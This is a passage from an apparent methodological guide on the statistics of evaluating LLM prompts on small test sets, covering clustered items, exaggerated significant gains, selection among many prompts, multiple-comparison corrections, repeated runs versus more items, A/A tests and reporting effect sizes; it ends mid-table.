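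Without pairing, all of these requirements would be 1.33 to 5.39 times as large (median 2.15). Pairing helps most when the two models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, because the difficulty of each question then cancels out. This is often true of two versions of a prompt for the same model, and a team that compares them on separate sets of questions loses this benefit.

### When several questions share a source

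All the calculations so far treat the items as independent. Test sets often contain several questions about the same document, and these tend to succeed or fail together. Twenty such questions contain less information than twenty unrelated ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per document and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on questions about the same document. With 20 questions from five documents and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. Dividing 20 by 1.9 gives 10.5, so the set is equivalent to about ten independent questions. It would be equivalent to 20 if the correlation were zero and five if it were one.

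The correlation varies greatly between test sets. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on two. One, GSM-Symbolic, contains mathematics problems that share a template and differ in details such as names and numbers. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, so two equally good models could easily end up 10 points apart.

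The other test set, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. With Qiu's correlations, twenty items in five groups of four would be equivalent to about six independent items if each group shared a template, and about 18 if each group shared a software project.

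These correlations describe a single model's scores, but a team comparing two prompts needs to know whether the flips cluster. If both prompts fail all four questions about a badly scanned contract, the questions' scores are correlated but nothing flips. If the new prompt explains one customer's refund policy and so fixes all four questions about it, those four fixes are one improvement.

Kotawala measured this second kind of clustering on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For most neighbouring pairs among the top ten models, the correlation within a subject was tiny. Between the models ranked fourth and fifth, it was 0.036, because their gap came mainly from particular subjects. Since each subject has about 859 questions on average, even this small correlation raised the number of questions needed to separate the two models from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains.

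Twenty items are too few to estimate the correlation between them. Qiu tried the usual remedy of resampling whole sources instead of single items. For sets of 40 tasks from two software projects, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Using results from earlier systems on the same tasks worked much better, and as few as three earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one. A team that has saved its item-level results from past prompts can use them to make the same kind of estimate.

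More questions about the same documents add little. With a correlation of 0.74, doubling the number of problems per template from five to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. At a correlation of 0.3, five documents are worth at most 5 / 0.3, or about 17 independent questions, however many questions the team writes about them. Detecting a 20-point gain takes about 51 independent questions, which the team could get by writing one question about each of 51 documents or four about each of 25.

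## If a twenty-item result is significant, how far can it be trusted?

A significant result on twenty items can be good evidence that a new prompt helps, if the team tested one plausible change and chose its analysis beforehand. It gives a poor estimate of how much the prompt helps, because only large observed gains can reach significance. The evidence is much weaker if the team tried ten prompts and kept the best, or chose its analysis after seeing the results.

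### Significant gains are usually too large

If a new prompt truly adds 10 points, most twenty-item comparisons will miss the gain. The exact test needs an observed gain of at least 30 points to reach significance, so every comparison that detects the improvement will show at least three times its true size. Across all comparisons, the observed gains average the true 10 points, so the exaggeration comes from looking only at the significant ones.

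The table shows the average gain among significant improvements when the new prompt breaks 5% of questions:

| True gain | Average significant gain | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 33 points | 3.3 times |
| 20 points | 36 points | 1.8 times |
| 30 points | 41 points | 1.4 times |

With the mid-p test, the smallest significant gain on twenty items is 25 points, so if a true 10-point gain reaches significance, the measured gain is still at least two and a half times the true one.

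Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. They find that it is small at 80% power, a factor of about 1.12, and becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. On twenty items, the exact test has only 45% power even for a 30-point gain.

Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48% (p = 0.015). Known influences on the sex ratio mostly shift it by about one percentage point. If the true difference were one percentage point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it by a factor of eight on average.

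The method requires a plausible estimate of the true effect from outside the study. A team could take one from a larger study of a similar change, such as Larson and Leach's, which found a gain of 6.2 points. If the team's own prompt has an effect of that size, a significant gain on twenty items will be almost five times the true effect, or more.

A weak effect can reach significance on twenty items with the help of luck, and the estimate then overstates the effect. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research* describes the belief that an effect must be strong to show up in so few items as the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy, a name it takes from Loken and Gelman.

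*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations have limited use in designing or interpreting studies, and prefers figures such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. Here that is 30 points, and stating it doesn't require guessing the true gain. In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) says he doesn't typically use the tools directly because he is reluctant to summarise results by significance at all. A team that reports every comparison, significant or not, largely avoids the problem.

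### When the direction can be wrong

A significant result can also be in the wrong direction, which Gelman and Carlin call a Type S (sign) error. They find that this becomes a concern when power falls below about 10%. That threshold assumes a 5% false-alarm rate, but the exact test on twenty items has a much lower rate, so it is better to calculate the risk directly.

The smallest significant result is six flips in the same direction. If a prompt fixes 15% of questions and breaks 5%, each flip is three times as likely to be a fix as a break, so six fixes are 3⁶ = 729 times as likely as six breaks. A significant result in the wrong direction is very rare, even though the power is only 3%.

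Now suppose the prompt fixes 11% of items and breaks 9%, for a true gain of 2 points. Six fixes are only (11/9)⁶ ≈ 3.3 times as likely as six breaks, and about 22% of significant results point the wrong way. A significant result is therefore most likely to mislead about direction when a change alters many answers with little net benefit, as a general rewording might.

### How many significant results are real?

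Suppose a team tests 100 changes, each on its own twenty items, using the mid-p test. Twenty of the changes add 20 points and the other eighty have no effect. At 31% power, about six of the twenty good changes come out significant. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, one or two of the eighty useless changes do too, so about 82% of the significant results are real.

If only five of the 100 changes work, the team can expect about 1.6 real findings and 1.6 false ones. The test has not changed, but a significant result is now no better than a coin toss. Smaller gains make matters worse, because power falls while the false-alarm rate stays the same:

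| Changes that work | Share real, if they add 20 points | Share real, if they add 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 82% |
| 1 in 5 | 82% | 54% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 20% |

Half of the false alarms look like harm, so counting only significant improvements raises the 82% to 90% and the 49% to 66%.

The calculation follows a formula that Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, made famous:

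share real = power × R / (power × R + false-alarm rate)

R is the number of changes that work divided by the number that do not. *Power failure* (2013) made the same argument about neuroscience. The median study in that field had a power of 21%, according to the later reanalysis *Power-up*. That figure is close to the exact test's power to detect a 20-point gain on twenty items.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that false claims are common but object that the model behind the formula severely understates how much evidence a study can provide. The table above also treats all significant results alike. When one change in twenty adds 20 points, a result with five items fixed and none broken has a 41% chance of coming from a change that works, compared with 94% for eight fixed and none broken. The team should look at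 the split as well as whether the result is significant.

*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* discusses another weakness of the model, which is that it treats every hypothesis as either true or false. Prompt changes have effects of many sizes, and few are exactly zero. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough guide to how much a team's past success rate should affect its confidence.

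### The best of ten prompts

Teams rarely write just one new prompt. Suppose a team writes ten equally good prompts, and any two of them disagree on 20% of items. If the team scores all ten on the same twenty items and keeps the winner, the winner will score about 11 points, or roughly two items, above their common accuracy through luck alone.

The difference between two prompts' scores has a standard deviation of √(0.20/20) = 0.10, or 10 points. Each prompt contributes half of that variance, so the luck in a single prompt's score has a standard deviation of 10/√2, or about 7.1 points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so luck adds an average of 1.54 × 7.1 ≈ 11 points to the top score among ten prompts. The average gain is 4 points with two prompts and 16 with fifty.

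Real prompts are not all equally good, and then the winner deserves some of its lead. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, κ is 1.54 for ten candidates, and h² is the share of the variation in measured gains that reflects real differences. If half of that variation is real and chance adds as much as before, σ is 10 points. The winner then appears 15 points better than the average candidate but is really about 8 points better. Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible, but its score overstates its real gain.

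The paper also considers a change that lowers the true score by 10 points. With a standard error of 10 points, which is typical of twenty items, the change will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured effect is about 15 points too favourable on average. A team that keeps every change that raises the measured score will therefore adopt some harmful ones and record them as gains.

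### Gains that shrank on new items

Programs that improve prompts automatically make this selection repeatedly, often on small sets. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested GEPA, a program that has a language model read an agent's failures and rewrite its prompts. The agent wrote research reports, which were scored from 0 to 1 on whether they answered correctly and cited sources that supported their claims. The best of seven versions raised the score by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose it, but by 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. The result on the 24 tasks therefore overstated the gain on other topics by a factor of about 2.6.

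Memorisation explains little of the gap. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers to training questions, yet its gain on those same questions was only 0.090. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. That is plausible, because the standard error on 24 tasks is about 0.065, so the best of six revisions could easily score 0.12 too high. In two further runs, gains of 0.290 and 0.147 fell to 0.130 and 0.112. The improvements in all three runs were real but smaller than they first appeared.

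Other gains vanished on new items. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an optimiser revised prompts for deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay under US law, and chose among the revisions on 25 items. For two models, the chosen prompts gained 20 and 12 points, or five items and three. On 49 new items, one prompt gained one item and the other lost one. On a privacy task, however, a gain of 23.3 points on 30 items grew to 26.3 on new ones. Across 17 revised prompts, the average gain fell from 7.9 points to 5.2 on new items.

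*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) shows how the number of attempts and items affects how far a gain can be trusted. Two optimisers each had a reported gain of 6 points on competition mathematics with the same model. SkillOpt, which edits a document of instructions, tested 20 edits on 50 problems, while GEPA scored three candidates on 100 problems.

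To see how large a gain luck alone could produce, the researchers simulated candidates with no real advantage. For each candidate, they took the selected prompt's gain or loss on each problem, shifted these values to average zero and flipped their signs at random. They then kept the best candidate. Over 20,000 repetitions, the best candidate typically gained 6.2 points under SkillOpt's conditions and 1.9 under GEPA's. SkillOpt's gain was therefore about what luck alone would produce, while GEPA's was larger than 95% of the simulated ones. On 250 new problems, SkillOpt's gain fell to 0.4 points, while GEPA's was still 4.4.

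With another model in the same study, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on 100 questions that require combining facts from several articles, but lost 3.2 points on 500 new ones.

A small set can also fail to separate a good prompt from a bad one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) rewrote the prompts for a panel of AI judges that check claims against evidence. Two rewritten versions each scored 16 out of 24, one item more than the original. On 120 new items, one scored 5.8 points higher than the original and the other scored 2.5 points lower.

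### Fresh items or a stricter test

A team can avoid selection bias by choosing the winner on one set of items and measuring it on another. The luck that raised the winner's score on the first set does not carry over, so if ten prompts are equally good, the winner's average gain on the second set is zero. A team with forty items could use twenty to choose and twenty to test.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that a separate test set keeps the team's choice of prompt from biasing the final score, so it is needed even when the model itself learns nothing from the test. For the same reason, a set stays fresh only once. If the winner disappoints and the team tries the runner-up on the same twenty items, the team is now using those items to choose a prompt.

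Testing on a second set of items also helps when the result on the first was significant. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows this benefit of replication for research in general. In the scenario where one change in twenty adds 20 points, 49% of significant mid-p results are real, compared with about 95% when a change is significant on two separate sets. However, only one in ten of the good changes passes both tests.

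The usual alternative to fresh items is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so when ten new prompts are each compared with the old one, each comparison must reach 0.005 instead of 0.05. On twenty items, the exact test then requires at least nine fixed items, even if none are broken, which is a gain of 45 points. Its power to detect a true 20-point gain drops from 20% to 2%, and the mid-p test's power drops from 31% to 5%.

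Comparing all ten prompts with one another is even more demanding. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the number of pairs as K(K − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten prompts. A prompt that breaks no items must then fix at least eleven to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. If only one prompt is good, Holm's method is no easier to pass. Arawjo also warns that common corrections can be too strict when the comparisons share items, as these do.

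On larger sets, results can stay significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Giummarra and colleagues applied Holm's method to eight comparisons on 250 or 500 questions each, and four remained significant. Another comparison's p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.19. Ji's better prompt fixed seven of the 120 new items and broke none (p = 0.016), but because it was one of seven alternatives, the corrected p-value is about 0.11. A second set of 120 items then gave a similar gain of 5.0 points, which is more reassuring than either p-value.

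If 20% of items flip and the comparisons are independent, testing ten useless prompts without a correction would produce at least one false alarm about 16% of the time with mid-p and 5% with the exact test. The exact test is so conservative with twenty items that its average false-alarm rate is already low enough for ten comparisons. Neither the exact test nor a correction makes the winner's score accurate. The Bonferroni threshold is 45 points, so a true 20-point gain would be significant only when it appeared more than twice its real size.

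### Choices made after seeing the results

A team can also get many chances to find significance while testing a single prompt. In the running example, with five items fixed and one broken, p is 0.22. Someone decides that the broken item's question was ambiguous. Dropping it leaves five fixed and none broken, and p falls to 0.0625. Someone else notices that the new prompt got another item right but in the wrong format. Accepting that answer makes it six fixed, which lowers p to 0.031.

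Each decision may be reasonable on its own, but nobody would have looked so closely at an ambiguous question that the new prompt had turned from wrong to right. If 20% of items flip, being allowed to drop one inconvenient item raises the false-alarm rate of the mid-p test from 1.7% to 4.5%. Small studies are especially vulnerable. *Power failure* gives the example of excluding three of twelve observations, which could turn an odds ratio of 1.00 (no effect) into 1.50, whereas three exclusions from a very large study might move it only to 1.01.

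Ioannidis allows for such choices with a term for the share of analyses that should have found nothing but are reported as findings. If that share is 10%, the proportion of significant results that are real in the one-in-five scenario drops from 82% to 45%.

Teams need to correct bad items. They can do so safely if someone reviews all twenty without knowing which prompt gave which answer, then applies any new scoring rule to both prompts.

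Writing the analysis plan in advance also helps, but only if the team has not already seen the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model, inspect the output and revise the analysis. It proposes committing to a plan for the next model to be released. A team testing prompts can get the same protection by using items that no one has yet run.

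Adding items until the result becomes significant also raises the risk of a false alarm. For example, a team might get p = 0.07, write ten more questions and test again. For an ordinary large-sample test at the 0.05 level, testing five times as the data accumulate raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts the 1974 result that testing ten times raises it to nearly 20%.

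The exact test starts with a lower false-positive rate, but repeated checking raises it too. Suppose a team checks the p-value after every flipped item, stops if it is significant, and gives up after twenty flips, which takes about 100 items if one in five flips. A useless change will reach significance about 11% of the time. The reported gain will also be too large, because the team stops near the point where chance favors the new prompt most.

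According to McPherson's calculation, requiring p below 0.0107 at each look corrects for ten planned looks. With the exact test, the smallest result that meets this threshold is eight items fixed and none broken.

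## Can repeated runs make up for having few items?

Repeated runs can partly make up for having few items. An expert may need an afternoon to write a new test item, while rerunning the same twenty takes minutes, so many teams repeat the runs and average the scores. Averaging removes much of the random variation in the model's answers between runs, but adding runs doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which twenty items the team chose.

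### Three sources of variation

If the team in the running example repeated its experiment from scratch, the new prompt might gain one item or seven instead of four. This could happen because a model can answer the same item differently on a second run, or because a different set of twenty might contain fewer items that the new prompt helps with. Rewording the same instruction, such as writing "keep answers short" instead of "be concise", could also make the result better or worse. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how rewording affects models, divides the variation in scores into these three parts.

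A team that wants to ship one exact prompt can ignore wording variation, because its customers will get that exact wording. But a team that concludes "telling the chatbot to be concise helps" is making a claim about many possible prompts after testing only one.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for how each kind of repetition reduces the uncertainty. Applied to the gain from a new prompt, and without the terms for temperature and for models that grade answers, it becomes

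variance of the measured gain = I/N + W/V + M/(N × V) + R/(N × V × K)

Here N is the number of items, V the number of wordings and K the number of runs. I is the variance in true gain across items, W is the variance in average gain across wordings, and R is the variance across reruns. M is the variance that arises because different wordings help on different items.

| | Item variation (I) | Wording variation (W) | Rerun variation (R) |
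|---|---|---|---|
| **More runs** | stays | stays | shrinks |
| **More items** | shrinks | stays | shrinks |
| **More wordings** | stays | shrinks | shrinks |

Adding items also reduces the rerun variation, because each new item adds its own answers. But a thousand items with one wording still test only that wording. In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals that ignore choices such as wording become less reliable as the number of items grows, because the intervals keep narrowing while the error from the wording doesn't shrink.

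### What ten runs buy

For a claim about one exact prompt, W drops out and M becomes part of I. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power, as given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is then

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √((I + R/K) / N)

R is now the sum of the two prompts' rerun variances. If a prompt answers an item correctly with probability p, its rerun variance on that item is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the prompt always passes or always fails the item.

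Miller's example compares two models on 198 questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain. R is then 1/3, and Miller sets I to 1/9. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would still leave 6.6. (Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' success rates, which makes I 1/12 rather than 1/9. The two figures should then be 12.9 and 6.8.)

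Now take twenty items, with I = 0.04 and R = 0.20. The first value means that the true gain differs between items with a standard deviation of 20 points. The second is what two prompts would produce if each answered eight of the items like a coin toss and the other twelve the same way every time. The last column below leaves out I, because it concerns only the twenty items in the set:

| Runs of each prompt | Detectable gain on new items | Detectable gain on these twenty items |
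|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 points | 28 points |
| 2 | 23 points | 20 points |
| 5 | 18 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 13 points | 4 points |
| Unlimited | 12.5 points | 0 |

Ten runs halve the smallest detectable gain on new items, but another forty reduce it by only two more points. The formula also slightly underestimates this threshold on a set this small. With ten runs, a t-test on the twenty item averages would need a gain of about 16 points.

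Collecting the same number of answers from more items, with fewer runs of each, makes smaller effects detectable. With one run of each prompt on 200 items, the minimum detectable effect would be 9.7 points, compared with 15 points for ten runs on 20 items. Messing found the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the score. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls first for new questions and then for new wordings.

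Repetition makes more sense when items are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of runs for a fixed budget:

K = √((R / I) × (cost of one item / cost of one run))

In the twenty-item example, R/I is 5, so ten runs per item is best when a new item costs twenty times as much as running both prompts on it once.

The benefit of repeated runs depends heavily on R and I, and Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they measured single models. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. In the twenty-item example, unlimited runs narrow it by 59%. Reruns are more useful for comparing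 two prompts than for scoring one because a single model's score contains all the variation in difficulty between problems, whereas a paired comparison cancels the part that the two prompts share.

#### Why not just set the temperature to zero?

Miller advises against removing the rerun variation by lowering the temperature so that the model always picks its most likely words. Suppose a model's success rates on the items of a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of one answer is 1/12 from differences between items plus 1/6 from reruns, or 1/4 in total. At temperature zero, each item becomes a certain success or a certain failure. This eliminates the rerun variance but triples the variance between items to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and further runs can no longer reduce it.

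Reruns often differ even at temperature zero. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times and found about as much spread at temperature zero as at 0.7. On a question-answering test, the best reasoning strategy outscored the second best in only 77% of paired runs, so a team that ran each strategy once would have had a fair chance of picking the wrong one.

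When the answer is a single word or letter, Miller suggests recording the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. This is better than repeating runs because it gives the item's success rate directly.

### Twenty items run ten times are not 200 items

Ten runs of twenty items produce 200 pairs of answers. Entering these pairs into a test as 200 observations is a serious error when the claim is about new items.

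In the same example, each pair of answers has a variance of 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24. Treating the 200 pairs as independent gives a standard error of √(0.24/200), or 3.5 points. The correct figure is √(0.06/20), or 5.5 points, because all ten pairs for an item share that item's true gain or loss.

Suppose the new prompt helps some items, harms others and makes no difference on average. Under the pooled test, any gain or loss above 1.96 × 3.5 ≈ 6.8 points counts as significant, and this happens about 21.5% of the time instead of 5%. More runs raise this false-alarm rate, to about 52% with fifty runs, because the pooled standard error keeps shrinking while the variation between items does not.

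The design effect for questions that share a document also applies to runs of the same item. The correlation between these runs is I / (I + R), or 1/6. The design effect is therefore 1 + 9/6 = 2.5, so the 200 pairs give the same precision as 80 independent items.

In the correct analysis, the team averages each prompt's ten runs on each item, subtracts one average from the other, and runs a paired t-test on the twenty differences. If the average score rises from 12.6 to 15.4 out of 20, a gain of 14 percentage points, this test gives a p-value of about 0.02, while the pooled test gives 0.00005.

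### Two kinds of accuracy

The smaller p-value is roughly correct if the team asks only whether the new prompt does better on these twenty items. Differences between items then add no random error, so the standard error is √(0.20/200), or 3.2 points, and a 14-point gain is overwhelming evidence.

Keller and colleagues formalise this distinction as benchmark accuracy versus generalized accuracy in the NIST report AI 800-3 (February 2026). Above all, they want evaluators to state which of the two they are estimating, because each needs its own interval. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √N, is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it treats differences in difficulty between the fixed questions as random error.

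Pooling runs can give an interval of the wrong width, both for new problems and for the problems already in the set. In the programming data, Zhou and colleagues found that an interval based on all 495 runs of a model was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems in the set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to each other were too close to tell apart.

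Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. In many cases, these gave narrower intervals than simple averages. But they require more assumptions, such as how difficulties are distributed, which are hard to check with twenty items.

The same models show where extra runs would help. NIST gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is valid, they were less consistent from run to run, and their scores varied less between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more on the second task, and extra questions would help more on the first.

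### What a p-value across runs covers

Researchers sometimes run a t-test on the total scores from repeated runs of a fixed question set. Dobariya and Kumar (2025) did this in *Mind Your Tone* to test whether politeness affects a model's answers. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, from very polite to very rude, and ran each tone ten times on ChatGPT-4o. Average accuracy rose from 80.8% with the very polite wording to 84.8% with the very rude one. Eight of the ten pairs of tones differed significantly, some with p-values below 0.001.

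These p-values account only for variation between reruns. They support the claim that the ruder wording would probably score higher again if someone reran the same 50 questions under the same conditions, but they are not evidence about other questions. The largest gap, four points, is equivalent to two questions out of 50. If it came from two questions that the model always got right when the user was rude and always got wrong when the user was polite, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.5.

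A later experiment reversed one of the original results despite its low p-value. In a follow-up paper, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) tested the same 50 questions with ten new runs on ChatGPT-4o. In 2025, very polite prompts had scored lower than neutral ones (80.8% to 82.2%, p = 0.0024), but this time they scored higher (82.2% to 80.4%, p = 0.023). Something had changed between the two sessions, perhaps the model served as ChatGPT-4o, and ten runs made close together could not reveal it. On 570 MMLU questions, very rude prompts scored 0.2 points higher than very polite ones.

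Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is an even clearer case. It gave the same answers in every run, so a t-test across runs was impossible and any difference between tones would have looked certain. Very rude prompts scored 8 points higher than neutral ones on the 50 questions (92% against 84%), but 3.9 points lower on the 570. The second difference was significant when Dobariya and Kumar tested it across questions, using the exact McNemar test and a correction for multiple comparisons.

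In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested models ten times on the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A small reasoning model, R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so two single runs would typically differ by about two problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on sets this small.

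Over ten runs on the 2024 problems, LIMR, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 30.7% and the original model 20.7%. That gap is more than six standard errors when only variation between runs is counted, so rerun noise is very unlikely to explain it. But on the 30 problems from 2025, LIMR scored 7.8% and the original 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such disappearing gains to overfitting, where developers in effect tuned their methods to the older problems. Whatever the cause, more runs on the 2024 problems would only have made the ten-point gain look more certain.

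Repeats can also miss the effects of hardware. In the same study, one model's score on the 2024 problems varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even though each score was an average over several runs.

### How much does rewording matter?

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, compared how much results varied when requests were reworded and when they were simply rerun, using 150 tasks in which a model must call software functions correctly. They ran each of three models ten times at temperature zero, and only one, three and four tasks, respectively, changed outcome. They also made four harmless changes to the requests, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. By their calculation, results varied 11 to 58 times as much between rewordings as between reruns.

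That ratio is misleading because it divides the variation of *individual tasks* under rewording by the variation of the *whole score* under reruns. Averaging over 150 tasks makes the second number much smaller. An appendix to the paper gives the rerun variation for individual tasks, with a warning that the two levels are not comparable. When both are measured on individual tasks, rewording causes about 1, 1.7 or 4.5 times as much variation as rerunning, depending on the model.

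Each model's average accuracy stayed within a range of about two points in this experiment. The rewordings mostly changed *which* tasks the model passed. In Messing's formula, this effect is part of M rather than W, and it averages out over many items. On MMLU, too, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

The share of variation that comes from rerunning the same prompt differs between tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models for new uses of plastic bottles, and reruns explained between 11% and 34% of the variation. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which varied the form of moral questions, reruns explained at least half of the variation in only 30 of 414 combinations of model and question.

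A team that wants to make a claim about an idea should therefore spread its runs over several wordings. Suppose the average gain varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, so W is 0.0025. In the twenty-item example, ten runs of one wording can detect a gain of about 21 points from the idea in general. Two runs each of five wordings take the same number of answers from the new prompt and lower this to about 17 points. (Both figures leave out M, which would favour the five wordings further.)

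### Testing a configuration against itself

Before comparing two prompts, a team can run the old one twice and compare the results as if they came from different prompts. Any difference must then come from variation between runs. Software companies call this an A/A test.

The number of items that flip between repeated runs is a better guide to noise than the difference in score. In *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, repeating the same condition changed the outcome of 12.1% to 14.3% of 224 tasks but moved the success rate by only 0.9 to 2.2 points. An effect above 2.2 points could still be noise, because each of those differences is a single draw and the next could be larger. If d of N items flip and each is equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the difference is √d / N. For this study that is 2.3 to 2.5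 points, and the paper requires an effect of roughly 3.8 to 4.2 points before treating it as more than noise.

In the running example, suppose four of the twenty items flip when the team runs the old prompt twice. The standard deviation is √4 / 20, or 10 points. With four flips, chance alone produces a gain or loss of four items, as large as the rise from 12 to 16, one time in eight. Switching to the new prompt flipped six items, only two more than rerunning the old one, so the flips alone are little evidence that the new prompt changed anything.

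Flip rates differ greatly between tasks, so a team should measure its own. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, then repeated the comparison with the same answers and instructions. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. The answers were fixed, so this variation came from the judge. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so they nearly cancelled. At that rate, about four of twenty prompts would change, and if each change were equally likely to favour either model, the four would split unevenly (3 to 1 or 4 to 0) more often than evenly.

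Yorke also uses these reruns as a baseline. When the judge received new instructions that put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions. Repeating a run with unchanged instructions changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts for one set and 19.3% for the other. Subtracting the average of those two rates from 26.9% leaves 6.7 points, so reruns alone would produce about three-quarters of the apparent effect.

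Identical configurations can appear to beat each other. In *SPRING-5*, Huang (2026) studied the documentation that an agent reads before using a software tool, and scored each version by how many calls the agent needed, with a heavy penalty for wrong answers. A conventional rule counts a reduction of at least 10% in this score as a win. When Huang compared documentation with an identical copy of itself, 11.9% of the comparisons met that rule. With a stronger model, 9.2% did.

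Huang's first attempt at this measurement used only the tools whose documentation was unedited at the end of an experiment, because those already provided identical copies to compare. For the stronger model, this left 11 of 20 tools, and none of their comparisons counted as a win. This result was misleading because the methods under test tend to edit documentation that is causing trouble, so the remaining tools were the stable ones. A team should therefore repeat all of its items, including the erratic ones.

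*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing models on business applications. In its database-migration tests, a model acting as a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature zero. The system withholds a model's scores until repeated runs show how much those scores vary. This is a sensible precaution, though only two repeats can give similar scores by chance.

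If a team runs the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Friday, a change to the hosted model in between will look like an effect of the prompt. Alternating the two prompts within one session avoids this. The team should also turn off response caching, because stored answers make reruns look perfectly stable.

If a configuration is compared with itself and no items flip, that is evidence only that its results are stable across reruns. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would have had no flips in such a comparison, yet the eight-point advantage of very rude prompts reversed on new questions.

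## How should the size of the effect be stated?

For the running example, a team could write: "The new prompt scored 20 percentage points higher (95% interval −6 to +42), fixing five of the twenty items and breaking one." Readers can see from this how large the gain was and how uncertain it is, which they couldn't work out from the p-value of 0.22 alone.

### Why the p-value is not enough

Five fixed items and one broken give the same p-value on a set of any size:

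| | 20 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| **p-value** | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| **Difference** | +20 points | +1 point |
| **95% interval** | −6 to +42 | −0.4 to +2.4 |

The team can conclude from 400 items that the new prompt makes little difference to accuracy, but results from twenty items are compatible with a small loss or a very large gain.

The numbers of fixed and broken items matter too, because the same rise from 12 to 16 is more uncertain when more items flip:

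| Fixed | Broken | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
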